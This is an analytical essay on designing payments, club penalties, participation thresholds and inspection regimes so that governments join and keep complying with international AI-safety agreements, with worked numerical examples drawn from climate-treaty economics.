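The programme aims to spread American technology and reduce reliance on rivals, and it does not pay governments to regulate AI. A country can qualify as a destination without promising to supervise anyone, and may even be easier to sell to if its oversight is weak.

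### An agreement without payments

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

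| Text | Date | Governments | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | To favour pro-growth policy over strict AI regulation |
| Paris Call | November 9, 2026 | 6 | To support outside testing and share incident alerts |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 15, 2026 | 10 | To protect sensitive technology through working groups |

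The Paris Call offered no payments and has the fewest governments, but the texts differ in too many other ways to conclude that payments attract members. The United States sponsored the other three, and many governments would sign a harmless statement to please it without any payment. The Paris Call was also less than a month old in early December, while Pax Silica had been open for signature for a year.

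The Call's membership also fits the theory. Because it offers no reward, it should attract governments and companies that already favour testing and miss those that would have to change. France and Canada already had public institutes working on AI safety, and several of the companies already allowed outside testing of their models. Promises qualified by "where appropriate" require little, so such members should find them easy to keep. The companies are more interesting signatories than the governments, because sharing incident alerts with competitors and governments could be a real change for them, and because three of them, unlike France or Canada, train or run frontier models.

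### Broadband money for states that do not regulate AI

American politicians have also tried to use side payments to limit AI regulation. In June 2025 Republican senators proposed $500 million in new money for broadband networks, on condition that states taking it stop enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 an executive order from Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. As far as federal law allowed, states with such laws would lose whatever was left of their existing broadband grants after they had paid to build networks. The grants totaled $42.45 billion, and officials expected about half to be left over.

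The 2025 offer would have suffered from the usual adverse selection, even though it was meant to pay states not to regulate AI rather than to make AI safer. A rural state with no AI developers and no plans to regulate them could have taken the money and carried on as before. The states whose regulation the sponsors most wanted to stop had the most to give up. California had far-reaching AI bills in progress and hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Colorado had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and New York's legislature had just passed a bill on frontier models.

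If Congress had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the existing grants, West Virginia would have received about $14 million for giving up very little, and California about $22 million for giving up its power to regulate the world's leading AI companies. California then passed a law in September 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

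The executive order put more pressure on states by threatening money they already expected, but the threat is weakest where there are the most AI laws to drop. California's whole broadband grant was $1.9 billion, well under 1% of one year's state budget. Poorer states with many homes still offline would feel the loss more, but most of them have fewer AI laws. Texas doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it has the largest grant of any state, at $3.3 billion, and passed its own AI law in 2025.

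Some states objected even though they would have lost little by accepting. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, urged Congress to drop the moratorium. They wanted to keep the power to regulate AI in case they needed it later. A jurisdiction that accepts also gives up laws it might later want to pass, so a payer that looks only at the laws already on the books will offer too little.

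## Which terms change who joins and who stays?

The broadband offer and the Pax Silica declaration each gave every government the same terms, no matter how much it would have to change. A payer can design its offer in many other ways. Some terms affect who signs and others affect who still follows the rules years later, and a term that helps with one can harm the other.

### Aiming at the jurisdictions that matter

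The simplest way to avoid paying jurisdictions whose behaviour the money won't change is to invite all of them but spend it on only a few. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), comments on the AI export programme by CNAS, a Washington think tank, suggests sending a welcoming message to all foreign markets but directing scarce resources to "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategic interests would justify. CNAS wants to sell technology rather than improve oversight, but a payer concerned with safety could divide its effort the same way.

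Careful governments will resent seeing a careless neighbour get paid, and some may make themselves look dangerous to qualify for payment. The payer can limit this by choosing whom to pay based on facts that are hard to fake, such as how much compute a jurisdiction had installed before the payer announced the offer.

A targeted government also knows how badly the payer wants it to join. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Does It Pay to Play?*, modelled donors that first decide whether to join a fund, which then bargains with one recipient. The more the donors would suffer without a deal, the weaker the fund's bargaining position and the fewer donors join. If the recipient would suffer too, the fund can bargain harder and more donors join. A group of payers may therefore do best when the pivotal government is itself worried about AI accidents.

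Ecuador offered to leave about a fifth of its oil under Yasuní National Park if donors paid it $3.6 billion, or about $350 million a year. Germany and Spain agreed to earmark $70 million in 2009, but too few other donors followed, and Ecuador's parliament approved drilling in 2013. The forest was worth protecting, but every donor could benefit from its survival without contributing.

### Waiting until enough others have signed

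Under a *minimum-participation clause*, an agreement binds nobody until enough governments have ratified it. This protects early signatories from bearing the costs alone. It can also stop free riding, as the earlier example of ten countries shows. Each act of restraint cost 2.5 and gave every country a benefit of 1, and without the clause only three countries would cooperate.

Suppose the agreement now takes effect only if all ten countries join. Each then gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 by joining, while a country that refuses prevents the agreement from taking effect and gets nothing, so all ten join. But if one refuses, the other nine could still gain 6.5 each by lowering the threshold and going ahead. A country that expects them to do this will stay out and get 9 instead of 7.5. The threshold therefore works only if governments believe that the others would give up the agreement if one country refused.

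Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, note that minimum participation clauses are especially common in treaties on global commons, where the temptation to free ride is strong. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested these clauses in economic experiments in which players chose the minimum number of participants themselves. The clause worked very well when the best outcome required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have made them better off, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would free ride.

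This is awkward for AI, where a few jurisdictions have most of the compute and a sensible agreement might bind only them. A threshold of 30 countries would be useless, because 30 countries without frontier developers could meet it. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 91% of the world's compute would require both the United States and China, since all countries except China together have about 90%.

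If an agreement can't take effect until particular countries join, each of those countries has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it, and it has never entered into force because several of them haven't ratified it. A payer should therefore require only the countries without which the agreement would be pointless.

### Making it worse to stay out

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club*, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he simulated the decisions of 15 countries and regions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries already in the club, the United States would face the following choice, in billions of dollars a year.

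| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from tariffs the United States would collect as a member, which bring it $36.7 billion. In this model, a modest tariff helps the country that imposes it, partly by pushing down the price of imports. A ban on chip exports lacks this advantage.

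Without a tariff, no region joined any of the simulated clubs. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3% was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 club achieved a lower average carbon price than the $50 club because so many regions preferred to pay the penalty. A payer that makes its rules stricter must therefore also increase the penalty, or it may get less restraint.

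Penalties also do little to change which countries are most likely to join. Across the 40 simulated clubs with tariffs, Canada joined 88% of the time and the European Union 83%, compared with 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon. Bourany (2024) finds that the best climate club would have a 50% tariff and still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries are major fossil-fuel producers, so they have unusually much to lose. Leaving them out is better for the club than lowering its carbon tax until they would join.

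Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because a treaty would first change trade law to forbid it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, think a promise not to retaliate lacks credibility, since countries keep tariffs low mainly because they expect others to do the same. If outsiders can retaliate, a country that joins a small club faces a trade war with most of the world. In their model, joining pays only if the number of other members exceeds

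½(*N* − 1) + *f*/(2*g*)

where *N* is the number of countries, *f* is what a country gains by free riding, and *g* is what it gains from free trade with one partner instead of a trade war. More than half of the other countries must always be in the club before the next one wants to join.

Barrett and Dannenberg then had students in Germany play the game in groups of five, with *f* set at 3. When *g* was also 3, a player gained by cooperating only if at least three of the four others did too. When *g* was 1, all four others had to cooperate. In some groups, one vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In others, the link took effect only if three players voted for it (four when *g* was 1), and those players then had to contribute.

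| | One vote is enough | A threshold of votes, which then bind |
|---|---|---|
| Trade worth a lot | 19 of 20 groups tried it; 15 succeeded | 19 of 20 tried it; almost all succeeded |
| Trade worth little | All 20 tried it; fewer than half succeeded | Three quarters tried it and succeeded |

The experiment shows why penalties and thresholds should be used together. A threshold makes governments slower to start a club, but much less likely to start one that collapses. The participants were students playing for a few euros, so their behavior is a poor guide to what China would do.

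When the European Union applied its own climate rules to international flights, the United States, China, India and others threatened retaliation, and the EU suspended the measure for them. Barrett described the case in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (2021). At the same event, the trade economist Pinelopi Goldberg objected that tariffs would fall heavily on poor countries, some of which emit too little to matter, and suggested starting with the five largest emitters.

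*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes limiting the heaviest penalties to carbon-intensive goods and having members take conservation measures in the same industries at home. This makes it easier to argue that the penalties are not protectionist. An AI club could similarly deny outsiders the chips needed for frontier training while leaving other trade alone. Most governments could not retaliate in kind, but China could by withholding minerals. A chip ban is therefore most credible against the countries whose participation matters least.

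### Making recipients compete

When a donor sets money aside for one country on condition that it reforms, the donor's officials usually want to spend the money even if the country fails to do so. The country knows this, so the condition has little force. Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?*, proposed that donors commit a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. If one country does nothing, the officials can still spend the whole budget by giving its share to the others, which makes the threat to withhold money believable.

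The United States tried something close to this with the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency created in 2004 that chooses countries by their scores on published indicators. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2010) compared changes in the control of corruption between countries with and without this incentive. It found strong effects immediately after the announcement, before any money could have arrived. The effect seems to have weakened later, as governments became less sure when the agency would pay and how much.

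A contest differs from an auction, in which governments compete by asking for less money. The American farmland auctions tended to choose owners who would have left their land alone anyway, and a contest that rewards good rules would likewise tend to choose governments that would have had them anyway. A contest that rewards improvement would avoid this problem but favour governments that started with poor rules. The payer also needs several similar contestants that do not agree to do little and share the money. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia might compete for data centres on these terms, but China has no comparable rival.

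### Different duties, and duties that grow

An agreement can require much less of governments that have little to restrain. A country with frontier developers might have to license large training runs, and a country that hosts data centres might have to identify their foreign tenants. A country without large data centres might only have to promise to adopt the same rules before it builds any. This makes compliance easier for most members without giving up much safety. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, cite a model in which stricter rules drive members away only if everyone must adopt the same policy.

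The categories will be contentious, as they were in the nuclear treaty. One compromise from the climate debate is a two-tier club, in which a first group sets a high carbon price and asks other countries to charge a fixed fraction of it, so the second group's price rises whenever the first group's does.

Members can also start with light duties and take on heavier ones later, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Whether this is necessary depends on how much strict terms deter governments from joining. Bernauer and colleagues counted the ratifications of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country, controlling for their subject and age.

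| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |

The last figure for assistance is almost certainly too large to be the effect of assistance alone. The study's examples of treaties that help developing countries include the conventions on climate change, desertification and the law of the sea, which most governments had other reasons to join. The study also counts every ratification equally, so it cannot show whether assistance brought in the countries that mattered.

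The result for monitoring and enforcement is encouraging but weak. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they acknowledge that many may have been little used in practice. Governments might react differently to inspectors who could enter a data centre and shut down a training run. The safer conclusion is that a payer should not abandon monitoring on the assumption that it always drives governments away, and should expect to lose some members if it sets precise limits.

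Starting with light duties can lead countries to put off preparing for stricter ones. Harstad shows that countries may invest too little in clean energy before a new round of climate talks, because those that have already invested can expect tougher limits. A government that expects a second AI agreement could likewise delay hiring inspectors so that strict rules still look expensive. The first agreement can reduce this problem by setting the dates and contents of later stages in advance, and by providing for a vote to tighten them if AI advances faster than expected.

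### Why a member keeps complying

A government decides once whether to join, but Harstad points out that it decides every day whether to comply. Suppose a member receives *p* at the start of each year, and following the rules costs it *k* a year. Breaking them for a year saves it *k*. With probability *d*, the payer detects the violation and expels the member, which then gets nothing from the agreement.

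An expelled member loses *p* − *k* next year and every year after that. Governments care less about benefits that come later, so each year of delay multiplies their value by a *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. The lost benefits are worth

δ(*p* − *k*) + δ²(*p* − *k*) + δ³(*p* − *k*) + … = δ(*p* − *k*)/(1 − δ)

The member therefore complies if

δ*d*(*p* − *k*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *k*

or, rearranged, if *p* ≥ *k* + *k*(1 − δ)/(δ*d*). The last term is a premium above the member's costs. If *k* is 10 and δ is 0.9, the payer must offer about 12.2 a year when it detects half of all violations, and about 21.1 when it detects a tenth. An attractive outside option adds its full yearly value to these figures.

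A member has nothing to lose from expulsion if the payer only reimburses its costs, as the Montreal Protocol's fund aims to. Paying the whole sum in advance is no better. A government would value 122 on signing the same as 12.2 a year forever, but it would already have the money when it decided whether to comply.

When detection is weak, the governments that had to change most are the first to cheat, while those that changed nothing still comply. At a payment of 20, members with costs up to 16.4 comply if the payer detects half of all violations. If it detects only a tenth, those with costs above 9.5 do better by cheating. Adverse selection therefore returns when members decide whether to comply, even if the payer overcame it at signing.

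Impatient governments also stop complying early. With a discount factor of 0.7, which might describe a government that expects to lose the next election, a payment of 20 secures compliance only if complying costs no more than 10.8, even if the payer detects half of all violations. These governments don't have to resign from the agreement when they stop complying. They can keep collecting the payment until someone catches them, so the list of members may not change.

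Other terms alter the payment required. The next table changes one term at a time, keeping *k* at 10 and δ at 0.9.

| Terms | Payment needed if the payer detects half of violations | If it detects a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at the start of each year | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| Payment at the end of the year, after an inspection | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| A violator still gets paid during a year's notice | 13.6 | 23.5 |
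| An expelled member keeps chips worth 30 to it | 15.6 | 24.4 |
| A 10% chance each year that the payer stops for no good reason | 14.7 | 33.5 |

Payment on delivery is cheaper for the payer because a violator risks losing this year's payment as well as future ones. But a poor government may be unable to hire inspectors or buy monitoring equipment before the money comes. The payer can cover those first costs in advance, preferably in a form that can't be used for anything else, and make the rest of the payment depend on results.

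### Hosted chips, shipped chips and what inspectors can see

An expelled member keeps any chips the payer has shipped to it but immediately loses access to hosted ones. If the member would keep chips worth 30, the necessary payment rises by 3.3 a year, whatever the chance of detection (fourth row of the table). Because chips age quickly, a payer that has to ship them can limit the value an expelled member keeps by sending small batches often.

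Hosting also makes detection easier, because the payer or its cloud companies run the machines and can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even if they do not read its data. But hosting shows only how a member uses the payment, and the agreement is meant to control its other AI work too. A member could use the hosted chips for hospitals and train a dangerous model on other chips at home.

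Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could already verify an agreement to share chips, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse. They think governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware, and a data centre that both sides trust to examine samples of each other's computing work without revealing secrets. A payer can therefore deliver chips as a reward today more reliably than it can check whether the recipient follows such rules.

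Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method would need better security than current chips have.

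Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could record its chips' work and inspectors could rerun samples to check the records. The data centre would have to show that the unexplained chip hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Another method would limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

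Most of these methods need years of development. A violator could spread training across many small sites, so inspectors may have to watch centres with only a few thousand chips. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help in the meantime. In the compliance condition, better inspection is often worth more than a larger reward. Raising detection from a tenth to a half saves the payer 8.9 a year on a member whose costs are 10, so the payer should be willing to spend up to that much on inspecting that member.

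### Who restrains the payer?

A payer that can switch off a member's compute can use that power to enforce the agreement, but also to demand something new, punish the member for an unrelated policy or back out after changing its mind. The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026 showed that access can end without warning. Even a 10% yearly chance of such a withdrawal raises the necessary payment, most of all when detection is weak (last row of the table). A member that may lose access whatever it does has less reason to comply, so a payer weakens its threat by keeping complete freedom to withdraw.

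Notice periods are the usual remedy. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, governments must normally give at least a year's notice before leaving a multilateral treaty. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the departure until November 2020. Notice gives a hospital system time to find another supplier, but the table shows that paying violators during a year's notice makes compliance more expensive to sustain. An agreement should therefore require long notice for a change of policy and allow immediate suspension for a serious violation.

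Someone has to decide whether the payer is responding to a violation or changing its policy. If the payer decides, it can call any policy change a response to a violation. A small tribunal that neither side controls would be better. Treaties with dispute procedures have higher ratification rates, which suggests that a tribunal need not deter governments from joining. It would have to act within days, because a large training run could otherwise finish before the hearing.

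The payer can also put money at risk through *escrow*, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it when agreed conditions are met. In the simplest version, the third party holds each year's payment until inspectors report, so the member knows the money exists and the payer knows a violator will not receive it. Escrow suits cash better than chips, which lose value in storage.

A second version pays the deposit to the member if the payer withdraws without cause. In the example, a member that receives 12.2 and has costs of 10 expects future benefits worth about 22. A deposit of that size would offset the 10% risk and bring the necessary payment back to 12.2. The deposit must be larger if the member would also be harmed by losing services built on the compute. A payer that intends to keep its promise loses only the use of the money while the third party holds it, so refusing to make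 a deposit would be some evidence that it does not.

Shared control of the hardware is harder. If both sides must agree before anyone can switch off a data centre, a violator can block its own punishment, but if either side can act alone, the member is no safer than before. One possible compromise would let either side pause the largest jobs for 30 days, keep hospitals and other essential services running, and allow only the tribunal to extend the pause. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre that both sides can verify, though mainly for checking compliance. Hosting a member's compute there would be a much larger undertaking, and the host country could seize the data centre.

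A promise from several payers can be more durable than a promise from one, because a single election is less likely to end it. France and Germany stayed in the coal partnerships after the United States left. Bayer and Urpelainen suggest that payers will join more readily if they receive benefits that non-payers do not, such as contracts to build the data centres. But every payer that expects such contracts has a reason to overlook violations by a good customer.

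### One offer before and after

Suppose 18 jurisdictions could join an agreement that requires inspectors to approve large training runs. Each has a discount factor of 0.9 and no outside option, and the possible cuts in risk add up to 100. These numbers are invented.

| Type of jurisdiction | Number | Yearly compliance cost of each | Cut in risk if all of them comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the same rules already | 10 | 0 | 0 |
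| Host that lacks inspectors | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Haven | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Rival frontier developer | 1 | 60 | 50 |

The payer first offers every jurisdiction 12 a year in computing time, available from the start of the year, and detects a tenth of violations. Everyone except the rival developer joins. Under these terms, only members with costs of 5.7 or less comply, so the hosts follow the rules, while the havens take the computing time without changing their behavior.

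The payer then notices that it is spending 120 a year on careful governments and overpaying the hosts. It cuts the payments to 1 for each careful government, to acknowledge its good conduct, and 5 for each host. Havens still get 12. The payer identifies each type from records made before it announced the offer, and pays only after an inspection. But inspections still detect only a tenth of violations, and at that rate a host would need 7.6 to comply and a haven 19, so both now do better by cheating.

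In a third version, the payer spends 30 a year on better inspections and detects half of violations. Hosts now need 4.4 and havens 11, so the same payments are enough.

| | Flat offer | Targeted offer | Targeted offer with better inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Members that comply | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Yearly payments, before any expulsions | 204 | 66 | 66 |
| Extra inspection costs | 0 | 0 | 30 |
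| Risk that the members' promises cover | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk removed | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The middle column shows why a payer that reduces information rents has to improve detection at the same time. The first offer gave each host 8 more than its costs, and the hosts stayed honest because they feared losing that 8.

The third version works for the havens only if inspections detect at least a third of violations. It still works with a 10% yearly chance of arbitrary withdrawal, but at 20%, both hosts and havens do better by cheating and the risk removed falls to zero. The result also assumes that all three havens comply, because if only two did, developers could move to the third. A clause that delays the havens' duties until all three have signed would remove their fear of losing customers to one another.

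None of the versions attracts the rival developer, which accounts for half of the possible cut in risk. Its costs are 60, and paying it that much in compute would give it more of what the agreement is meant to control. It might accept restraint by the payer's own developers instead of payment. The payer could write this into a second stage, with equal inspections in both countries and limits that take effect only when both have ratified them.
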